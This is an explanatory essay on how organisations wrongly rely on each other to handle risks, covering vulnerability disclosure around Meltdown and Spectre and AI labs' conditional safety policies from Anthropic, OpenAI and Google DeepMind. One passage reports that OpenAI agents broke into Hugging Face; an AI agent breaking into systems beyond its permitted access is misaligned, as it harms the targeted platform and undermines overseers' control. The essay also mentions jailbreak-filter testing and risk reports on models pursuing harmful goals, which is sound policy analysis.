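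Suppose an official notices that a lab is still selling a model that some researchers have criticised. The official might think that the lab wouldn't sell the model if it were dangerous, or that the lab must be fixing it. Learning of a bad test result would correct the first belief but might not change the second. To check the second, the official would have to ask the lab what it is doing.

### How companies share news of a security flaw

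In computer security, people usually report a danger through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling affected companies about a flaw privately so that they can fix it before it becomes public. Art Manion, of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, explained the process to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018). A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the vendor, the company that makes the product, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor then confirms the problem and prepares a fix. The period of secrecy before publication, known as an embargo, exists because news of a flaw that nobody can yet fix mostly helps attackers.

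The finder often sets a deadline as well. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally gives a vendor 90 days before publishing what it found. A finder with a deadline doesn't have to guess whether the vendor will act, because the public will learn about the flaw even if the vendor does nothing.

Manion considers the disclosure process largely solved when there is one finder and one vendor, but unsolved when a flaw affects many companies. The makers of the faulty component should hear first, followed by the companies that build it into their products and, in rare cases, the operators of major services and critical infrastructure. He warns that long supply chains can make it unclear who is responsible for telling whom.

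A company also has a good reason to tell as few others as possible, since any of them could leak the secret. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 10% after telling ten organisations and 63% after telling a hundred. A company that keeps quiet for this reason isn't relying on anyone else to speak.

Manion's experience suggests the danger of leaks is real but modest. CERT/CC tells more organisations than many vendors would, yet across tens of thousands of cases in 30 years, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had informed. He knew of none by the US government's cyber-response teams.

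### Who knew about Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are design flaws in computer processors that affected nearly every computer made in the previous twenty years. They could let a program read another program's passwords or other private data. Several groups of researchers discovered them independently. One of these groups, Project Zero, informed the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017.

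The companies agreed on an embargo. Because the flaws were complicated to fix, Project Zero extended its 90-day deadline, eventually to 9 January 2018. Hints began to appear in public in November, and the news broke on 3 January. The US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that warned the country about computer threats, learned of the flaws from the news. Intel (2018) confirmed in a letter to Congress that it first discussed the flaws with US-CERT on 3 January, seven months after hearing of them from Google.

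Congress wrote to seven companies to ask why they had handled the disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre as they did. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of them had told US-CERT or CERT/CC in advance. At a hearing in July 2018, Senator John Thune said only IBM had told anybody in the US government beforehand, and Arm's representative replied that Arm had done so too (MeriTalk, 2018). Arm may have informed an agency other than US-CERT, but the accounts are hard to reconcile.

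Some foreign companies learned of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws before the American government did. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Intel first told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo. Senator Thune said Huawei had also known. Makers of computers and cloud services needed early notice to test and install the fixes, but telling Chinese companies meant that the Chinese government might have learned of the flaws while the American government was still unaware of them.

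The secrecy also hurt defenders. CERT/CC says that coordinators who hear about a problem late have to rush to understand it while they are already writing advice about it, so their advice can be wrong. Some of the hurried fixes also made computers unstable or stopped them from starting, though Manion attributes this partly to how hard the flaws were to fix.

### What the companies said about their silence

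Alphabet, Google's parent company, told Congress that it had left the chipmakers to decide whether to inform the government, as was its standard practice (Nellis, 2018, *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*, Reuters). Google also said that it doesn't analyse the risk from flaws in other companies' products (*Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, Tom's Hardware).

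The letter shows that Alphabet relied on others, so the case meets part 2 of the test for double counting. The other parts are doubtful. Part 1 requires that Google lowered its estimate of the risk because it expected Intel to tell the government, which it can't have done if it made no estimate. Part 3 depends on whether the chipmakers had taken on the job. Intel says it planned to brief governments before 9 January, so Alphabet had some basis for relying on it, even if nobody had promised to do it soon. Part 4 requires that Alphabet did less than usual, which it didn't if it never informs governments about other firms' flaws.

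Asked whether the embargo could harm critical infrastructure or other technology companies, Intel wrote in its letter that there was "no indication" that anyone had exploited the flaws. Nellis reports that this was why Intel kept quiet, but the letter is less clear. On its choice of whom to tell, Intel wrote that before the leak it had informed only companies that could help protect users. Tom's Hardware concluded that Intel had given no reason for leaving the government out.

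On either reading, Intel fails part 2, because it could believe that nobody had attacked yet, or want to limit leaks, without counting on another party to warn the government. However, the absence of known attacks was weak evidence that none had happened. Sri Sridharan of the Florida Center for Cybersecurity told the Senate that there was no way to track whether anyone had used the flaws.

Intel argued, reasonably, that telling more people would have increased the risk of a leak without producing fixes any sooner, and that it had followed accepted practice. The standards it cited included CERT/CC's own guide to disclosure. Manion, whose team wrote the guide, agreed that the vendors had followed current practice and called the process "reasonably successful". But he thought they had put too much weight on secrecy, and said the existing guidance allowed them to tell the government sooner.

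He also mentioned a difficulty vendors had raised. Governments are both customers and regulators, and a global company that tells one of them about a flaw has to decide which others to tell. Microsoft addressed this with a programme that notified qualifying governments five days before a flaw became public. In this case, it would have notified them on 4 January, a day after the leak.

The government's assumptions are harder to establish. Senator Bill Nelson called the lack of disclosure "just baffling and also inexcusable", so he seems to have expected companies to report flaws this serious, though they had never promised to. In MeriTalk's and CyberScoop's coverage of the hearing, no one raised whether any agency had done less, such as searching less for these flaws itself, because it shared this expectation.

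### The team at Google that nobody told

A less famous part of the story comes much closer to double counting. Matt Linton, who worked on Google's incident response team, described it in a security conference talk in August 2018, which TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018) covered. His team protects Google's own systems, which run on the affected chips. Project Zero is also part of Google, but it doesn't warn the company early, because it wants to treat every vendor alike.

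On 1 June, Project Zero emailed the chipmakers that it had told nobody else, "including Google", and that informing others was now their responsibility. According to Linton, the chipmakers missed that part. They began to notify companies such as Microsoft but apparently assumed that Google already knew, since its own researchers had found the flaws. Linton's team heard about the flaws in mid-July, 45 days late.

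Project Zero expected the chipmakers to tell Google, and the chipmakers assumed Project Zero already had. The chipmakers meet the last three parts of the test: they relied on Project Zero to act, Project Zero had expressly declined to, and they did less as a result. They probably meet the first part too, if they thought Google's users were safer because Google had been working on the problem since June. Project Zero had a better excuse because it had said in writing who should tell Google, but it had no confirmation that the chipmakers had agreed to do so.

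This is Linton's account, and the chipmakers might tell it differently. The mistake was also limited, since it concerned one notification and somebody corrected it within weeks. But these were experienced security teams that could have settled the matter with one question. Hume thought two neighbours could manage their meadow because each could easily know the other's mind. The chipmakers could also have easily learned what Project Zero intended, since the answer was at the end of a paragraph in an email the teams had exchanged.

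Microsoft told Congress that complicated cases call for a different way of communicating. Carnegie Mellon University's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018) quotes Microsoft's letter, which contrasts a finder contacting each company separately with a "shared bus", where all the affected companies talk to each other through conference calls and mailing lists. On a shared list, somebody would have been more likely to notice that Google's response team was missing.

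### Patches that exist and patches that people install

Congress also objected to how the companies described their progress. Intel's letter said that by the time of the leak, significant fixes were "already available and in place". On 17 July 2018, Thune and Representative Greg Walden wrote to CERT/CC that "available" and "in place" are different claims. A patch is available once the vendor has published it, but it is in place only when people have installed it, which may take weeks or months if they need to test it first. The two chairmen warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk.

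CERT/CC replied on 26 July and agreed about the wording. It also pointed out that most vendors can only publish a patch and explain it, and that users are often responsible for installing it. Some users never hear about the patch, some lack the skill to install it, and some decide to accept the risk. But CERT/CC disagreed that companies should keep a flaw secret until everyone affected has had time to apply the fix. Nobody can privately notify millions of users, so publishing is usually the only way to reach them.

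How much a patch reduces risk depends on how many computers have it. If a patch works perfectly but only 60% of computers have it, the other 40% are still exposed. A vendor that lowers its estimate of the risk as soon as it publishes the patch is counting on users to install it, while users who believe the problem is "fixed" are counting on the vendor. Both could be relying on an installation that never happened, even though the vendor has done its own work.

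Companies changed their behaviour after the leak. Thune noted at the July hearing that several companies had told the government about further variants of the flaws more than a month before the public heard. He told reporters afterwards that he would prefer companies to do this without a law requiring it, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Senator Maggie Hassan was more inclined to require the government's suppliers to report flaws to it.

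Nobody seems to have measured whether companies behave like Darley and Latané's participants. A suitable study would compare how quickly people report flaws that only they know about with how quickly they report flaws that others also know about or that affect many companies. This would be difficult to do well because researchers rarely publish the date on which they first suspected a flaw, and flaws that affect many companies tend to be harder to understand and fix, which would cause delays even if nobody were waiting for anyone else. The Meltdown and Spectre letters describe a single case, and Congress asked for them because the reporting had gone badly. They are evidence that competent organisations can mistakenly rely on each other, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

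### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Deciding whom to tell is harder with AI, because a method that gets one chatbot to ignore its safety training may also work on several rivals' chatbots, and a flaw in a model can affect every company that has built a product on it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argued that outside researchers who find such flaws lack the reporting system that exists for ordinary software. They proposed standard report forms and rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes at AI companies that protect those researchers from legal threats, and better ways to pass reports on to everyone the flaw affects.

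The shared infrastructure bears most on double counting. A researcher who finds a flaw in one lab's model may tell that lab and assume it will warn the others. The lab may reasonably assume that the researcher has already told the other labs, as the chipmakers assumed about Google. A central body responsible for passing on reports would remove that uncertainty. But labs and researchers would then rely on that body, so it would have to make clear which reports it forwards and to whom. If it only stored reports in a database, both might assume that it was sending out warnings.

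Ordinary disclosure also depends on the vendor being able to provide a fix. A lab that runs its own model can change it for every customer at once, which avoids some of the trouble with uninstalled patches, but it can't change copies that people have downloaded. Some problems, such as a model's ability to help with hacking, aren't faults in the usual sense. The lab may be able to restrict access, but everyone whose systems the model could be used to attack also needs to prepare.

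### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

The best recent example of that kind comes from Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), which announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The labs reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The government referred to the weaknesses publicly on 2 December. The labs named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

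So the government heard before the public did, unlike in 2018. This may be partly because these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. Project Zero could report a faulty chip to the company that made it. A finder who normally tells the vendor and leaves the rest to them has nobody obvious to tell about a weakness in mathematics, and a government that sets cryptographic standards and runs many sensitive networks is a sensible place to start.

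Both labs reported what they found, though each could in principle have left the report to the other. This is mildly encouraging, but it's a poor test of the bystander effect. The statement doesn't reveal whether either lab knew of the other's work when it reported, or whether they found the same weaknesses. According to the statement, the labs reported "promptly" but won't publish exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't check how long either waited.

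The labs kept working on the problem after they reported it. They say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. They are also moving their own systems to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Part 4 would require the labs to have done less because the government was involved, and they don't appear to have done so.

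The mistake is more likely among the many organisations that still use the older cryptography. The replacement already exists, but like the patches for Meltdown and Spectre, it protects only those who install it. Two leading labs and the US government can't upgrade a bank's systems, but a bank that reads that they are working closely together might conclude that they are handling the problem.

The official messages may not have made this easy to see. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat on 2 December. The same day, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice. Both could be true, since a threat can be serious without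 being immediate. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, after which the labs and the government coordinated to calm people down.

The labs and the officials have seen the findings, so their shared view that there is no immediate threat to the public deserves weight. But they consulted each other about what to say, and the officials may have learned most of what they know from the labs. If the bank's security manager treats the two statements as independent opinions, he or she will be too confident that the upgrade can wait.

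## Lab commitments that depend on what others do

Several AI labs publish safety policies that set out what they will do if their models become dangerous, and a few of these policies also describe what the lab expects from governments or competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is especially useful evidence because Anthropic has revised it publicly since September 2023 and has explained which of its original hopes failed.

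### The help Anthropic expected from governments

Anthropic based its 2023 policy on conditional commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

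Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had always expected some of the later safeguards, such as preventing foreign states from misusing a model, to be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that by the time its models needed these safeguards, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would work with it on the ones it couldn't achieve alone. Instead, it wrote, government action on safety had "moved slowly", and politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

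Some of the other hopes came true. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and some governments began to require labs to publish such policies. But a law requiring a lab to publish its plan doesn't provide safeguards the lab can't build. Anthropic's verdict predates the White House accord and the Trump administration's request that OpenAI stagger a release, so it covers the policy's first two and a half years but not the rest of 2026.

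Protection against theft by the most capable spies is the clearest example of a safeguard that one company cannot provide alone. RAND, an American research institute, has defined security levels for model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run a model. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Anthropic quotes RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

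Either the lab or the government can stop a dangerous release alone, but SL5 requires both. If the government offers its expertise and the lab doesn't use it, the weights are still easy to steal, and the lab's best efforts aren't enough without the government's help. The only way the lab can fully prevent theft by itself is not to create the model.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a capability level would alert governments to the danger. But its tests seldom gave a clear answer. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were available before such studies finished. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude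 Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

A lab in this position can overestimate the chance of a government response even if it is right about how governments react to clear evidence. If officials would act on a clear warning 80% of the time, but the tests produce one only half the time, the chance of a response is 40% (assuming officials never act without a clear warning).

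### Did the early policy double count?

Anthropic's plan for its most capable models included a response it expected from governments, and no government had undertaken it. This nearly meets the first three parts of the test for double counting. But the case fails part 4 because the early policy also required Anthropic to pause unilaterally if the safeguards weren't ready, no matter who should have provided them.

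A lab following Anthropic's 2023 policy could have been as hopeful about government help as the lab in the original worked example, but it would have had to use the 20% figure until that help arrived. A lab can hope for help without double counting as long as its decision to go ahead doesn't depend on that hope.

In February 2026 Anthropic promised less than before, which looks like part 4, but part 1 fails because by then it no longer expected governments to respond in time. Unlike a lab that double counts, Anthropic relaxed its commitment because help hadn't come, rather than because it expected help.

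A weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss. If Anthropic had known in 2023 that governments would be slow, it might have started ambitious security research earlier or made a promise it could keep alone. Expecting help may also have made it easier to leave ASL-4 undefined. Anthropic says it did so because nobody could yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. That is plausible, and both explanations could be true. Even so, this would be double counting only if governments had also done less because they were relying on Anthropic, and Anthropic attributes their slowness to economic priorities.

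### What version 3 changed

Anthropic has made several smaller revisions since February. As of 2 December 2026, its latest listed version was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026).

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are nearly the same for well-known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations there. They differ most for AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer should also show that its own staff, including the chief executive, couldn't misuse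 it in this way.

Anthropic's own plans for such a model are more limited than the recommendation, and the gap is widest where Anthropic expects the most danger. The plans include research on unusually strong security, detailed records of all important AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and published Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic says it can't unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

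Anthropic justifies the separation as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused to add safeguards while the others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and promote the public benefit. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

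Many of the plans are now goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as binding, but promises to report whether it meets them. The goals have led to at least some work. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that did at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. But this goal didn't require Anthropic to delay a model while its competitors moved ahead, so meeting it is weak evidence that a lab would keep to a non-binding goal that did.

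### How marginal-risk reasoning works

Anthropic's argument opens the way to marginal-risk reasoning, which means judging one's own system by the risk it adds to what other developers' systems already pose. Suppose that three labs have similar models with dangerous hacking skills. An attacker needs only one model with weak safeguards, so a second or third adds little:

| Labs with weak safeguards | Risk of a disastrous attack |
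|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 21.5% |

If all three labs have weak safeguards, each can correctly say that strengthening its own would cut the risk by only half a percentage point. These reductions add up to 1.5 points, but strong safeguards at all three labs would cut the risk by 19.5 points, from 21.5% to 2%. Most of the risk is therefore missing from the labs' estimates of what each of them adds. The opposite happens in double counting. In the original example, the lab and the government together took 24 points of credit for responses that neither had made.

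Now suppose that a lab thinks strong safeguards are worth the cost only if they cut the risk by at least 3 points. If it expects both rivals to be careless, it won't bother, because it would gain half a point. If it expects both to be careful, its own carelessness would raise the risk from 2% to 20%, so it will be careful too. If each rival independently has a chance *p* of being careful, the expected reduction, in percentage points, is:

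18*p*² + 1 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.5(1 − *p*)²

This is at least 3 when *p* is above about 36%, so the lab will be careful only if it has some confidence in its rivals.

A danger can go unaddressed when labs double count, which assumes that others will act, or when they reason about marginal risk, which assumes that others won't. Warning a lab that "nobody else is going to deal with this" corrects double counting, but a lab that reasons about marginal risk will take the warning as confirmation that its own safeguards would achieve little.

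The beliefs behind marginal-risk reasoning may be true. If rivals are careless, better information about them won't change the lab's decision. Their behavior has to change, for example through a law that binds all of them or an agreement they can verify. If the lab is wrong, and its rivals would be careful as long as everyone else were, credible evidence of their intentions may be enough to change its decision.

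A lab can make both mistakes at once. It might argue that its model adds only half a percentage point to a risk of 21%, and that the 21% is tolerable because the government will deal with it. The lab then uses the argument about rivals to avoid reducing its own contribution and the one about the government to avoid worrying about the total. If the government has no plan to deal with the risk, the lab is also double counting.

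### Anthropic's conditions for using the argument

Version 3 partly protects against this combination. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. In the three-lab example, Anthropic would have to disclose both that the overall danger was high and that its own share was small.

If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and partly relies on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must also cover:

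- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits would come from keeping its models available or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage suitable regulation

The requirement to describe its advocacy is particularly relevant to double counting, because a lab that blames the absence of regulation for its decision has to show that it tried to get some. This makes it harder to assume that the government will respond without any effort from the lab. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve it.

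These duties depend heavily on Anthropic's judgement, because it decides whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether the argument played a major role. It must obtain outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report both covers models that cross its threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. A lab that reported a moderate overall risk could avoid the extra duties.

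But Anthropic doesn't have to use the argument in every assessment. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight main claims to assess the danger that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own. They include claims that the expected harm from known problems is low and that the company would probably catch or limit several kinds of serious harm. The claim that competitors' models are worse is not among the eight.

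In version 3, Anthropic also makes a questionable assumption when it describes marginal-risk analysis as taking account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example, each lab treats the other two labs' weak safeguards as unavoidable, although each of those labs could strengthen its own. "Unavoidable by us" would be more accurate, but even that ignores any influence one lab has on another.

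### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead |
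| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | It will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay |

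Anthropic promises to be careful if all its competitors are, and not to use the race as an excuse if it is far ahead. These promises are useful because, in the three-lab example, a lab that expects both rivals to be careful has a strong reason to be careful too.

None of the three requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with a single careless competitor. The collective action argument is about that situation, which is probably the most dangerous one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and an April 2026 revision made clear that it remained free to do so. But a government that needs to know whether Anthropic will pause can't rely much on that freedom.

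The requirement that *all* relevant competitors be careful is also hard to satisfy. With four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safeguards, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Two labs could also end up waiting for each other if each promises to adopt expensive safeguards once it has strong evidence that the other has adopted them. If neither starts, neither has broken its promise. The promises would keep both labs careful once they had adopted the safeguards, but wouldn't get either lab to start. One lab could go first, as Anthropic partly proposes to do by setting an example, or an outside body could check both labs and have their commitments take effect on the same day.

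### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI begins from the opposite default. It keeps its promised safeguards unless it learns that a competitor has behaved badly. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, sets four conditions:

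1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The different defaults matter when a lab can't tell what its competitors are doing, which is likely to be common. In that case, OpenAI must keep its safeguards under this clause, while Anthropic must carry out its own plans but doesn't have to meet the stricter standard that would apply if it knew its competitors were careful.

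In the three-lab example, OpenAI's conditions would prevent any lab from starting a decline in safeguards. While all three labs have strong safeguards, none can cite a careless rival as a reason to weaken its own, and the first to weaken them would raise the risk from 2% to 20%. But once a lab without such a clause does this, the other two can each argue that following it would add a percentage point or less, which they might not consider meaningful. They would have to stay more protective than the careless lab, but could still end up only slightly better than it.

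OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI doesn't list public acknowledgement as a condition for doing this. Outsiders could therefore see a formal adjustment but miss a decision that depended on a rival's carelessness.

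In August 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the adjustment clause. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework when it rated the Astra model "Critical" for hacking ability. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replaced the April 2025 framework by early December, so the clause probably still stands.

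The delay is awkward because OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. In the meantime, it did strengthen its safeguards by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and expanding its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. It took these steps after an incident of its own and didn't make them conditional on competitors doing the same.

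### Google DeepMind and the EU's "similarly safe" rule

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, arguing that they would benefit society much less if only one company adopted them, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Anthropic later took a similar position, so all three labs have tied part of their safety commitments to what their competitors do.

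The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also allows comparisons between models, but being slightly safer than a dangerous rival's model isn't enough. A lab can do less assessment work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, provided the lab has no reasonable grounds to consider the reference model unacceptably risky. OpenAI, for example, doesn't consider it necessary to update its report on such a model at the regular six-month check.

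In the three-lab example, a lab using marginal-risk reasoning starts from a world where the risk is already 21% and concludes that adding another half a percentage point is tolerable. Under the EU's rule, a model with weak safeguards can't serve as the benchmark merely because it is already on sale. The rule saves a lab from repeating work on a model much like one it has good reason to think safe, but it doesn't make a model acceptable because of danger elsewhere.

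OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, has no equivalent of the adjustment clause. If the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI says it won't deploy the model without further safeguards. For a model covered by both frameworks, OpenAI might therefore be able to relax a requirement under one and still have to meet an absolute standard under the other. How much this constrains the company depends on what level of risk is acceptable, which is partly for OpenAI to decide.

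### Can anyone rely on a promise the lab may revise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably, and expected some people to be upset.

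This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise. It also shows how the earlier policy could have led someone else to double count. An official who believed Anthropic could not back out of its commitment to pause might have seen less need for a law. Under the four-part test, that official would have been relying on a response that Anthropic had announced but kept the right to cancel.

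The official also couldn't have fixed this by relying on the commitment slightly less. Anthropic was most likely to drop it if competitors were close behind and governments had done nothing, which is also when a pause would have hurt the company most and a law would have been most needed. The lack of regulation could therefore remove both safeguards at once.

Critics of this defence can reply that a promise is useful mainly when keeping it requires a sacrifice, since a lab doesn't need to bind itself to do what it would do anyway. If the lab can revise the promise when competitors catch up, those competitors can't rely on it and have less reason to make a similar one. Defenders can answer that a promise the lab couldn't keep would have been worse, because outsiders would have kept counting on it until it failed. Anthropic at least told outsiders to stop counting on its promise in February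 2026, before it reached the higher safety levels, and said it had rejected defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance would be easy.

The more important disagreement is about how much influence one lab has. The case for version 3 works best if competitors would carry on regardless. But Anthropic itself credits the first version with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months. In the three-lab example, a lab that expected both rivals to be careless would gain only half a point from being careful. If its example had a probability *x* of persuading both to follow, the expected gain would be:

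0.5(1 − *x*) + 19.5*x* = 0.5 + 19*x*

This passes 3 points when *x* is above about 13%, so even modest influence on rivals could make strong safeguards worthwhile. A marginal-risk calculation that treats rivals' behaviour as fixed omits this benefit. But publishing a policy is much easier than halting a training run, so the fact that labs copied the 2023 policy is only weak evidence that they would copy a pause.

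Some critics object more to the race itself than to the wording of the policy. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market flotation. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. In their view, a lab that says it has to keep up with the leaders adds to the pressure on everyone else to hurry.

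Later that month, amid wider calls to slow AI development, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So at least one lab was willing to make some sacrifice to slow down, although pausing general release is a smaller sacrifice than pausing development, since the lab can keep training models and using them itself. A government can take this pause into account while it lasts, but would need a firmer commitment from Anthropic before counting on another.

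## What labs and governments say they expect of each other

If a government counts on a lab's voluntary pause, the lab can still end that pause whenever it likes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think governments and labs commonly rely on each other in this way. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they often meet policymakers in Washington who think the AI companies have their systems under control, and regularly see people in the industry who say that regulation will fix the problem. They conclude that "just about everyone in power" seems to imagine somebody else solving it.

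This is Yudkowsky and Soares's account of conversations with people they mostly don't name. They single out only Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, for his remark that humanity would rally if the risk got high enough. They also say "often" and "regularly" without saying how many people they spoke to. If they had met 100 policymakers and 20 had told them that the labs had AI under control, "often" would be fair but "just about everyone" would be badly wrong. They argue that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone, so they have a reason to notice and remember complacency. But they did have these conversations, and officials may be franker in a private meeting than in a speech.

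Part of their argument is an inference from politicians' talk of winning the AI race. They reason that nobody can win a race to superintelligence unless someone solves the technical problems, so the politicians must be assuming that the engineers will. They acknowledge that this inference is weak, since the politicians might only have better chatbots in mind. An AI policy adviser they know said in June 2025 that Congress generally didn't believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence.

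If the adviser is right, many legislators fail part 1 of the test for double counting, because they don't believe in the danger and so aren't relying on the labs to deal with it. In the formula for an all-in estimate, their P(harm | no response) is low, whereas the policymakers in the original claim have a high P(response). Telling a legislator that the labs have no plan would correct only a mistaken belief that P(response) is high.

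Yudkowsky and Soares don't cite a survey. A good survey would ask officials how likely the labs are to carry out a named task, ask the labs in confidence whether they intend to, and then do the same with the roles reversed. If officials gave an 80% chance that a lab would run a certain test before release, and only 40% of labs planned to, the officials would be overestimating the labs by 40 percentage points. Asking only about expectations wouldn't show whether they were accurate. Public statements are a poorer substitute for such a survey, but labs and governments made many of them in 2026.

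### The calls to pace AI development

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The next month, employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was among the AI leaders who said they supported pacing AI development.

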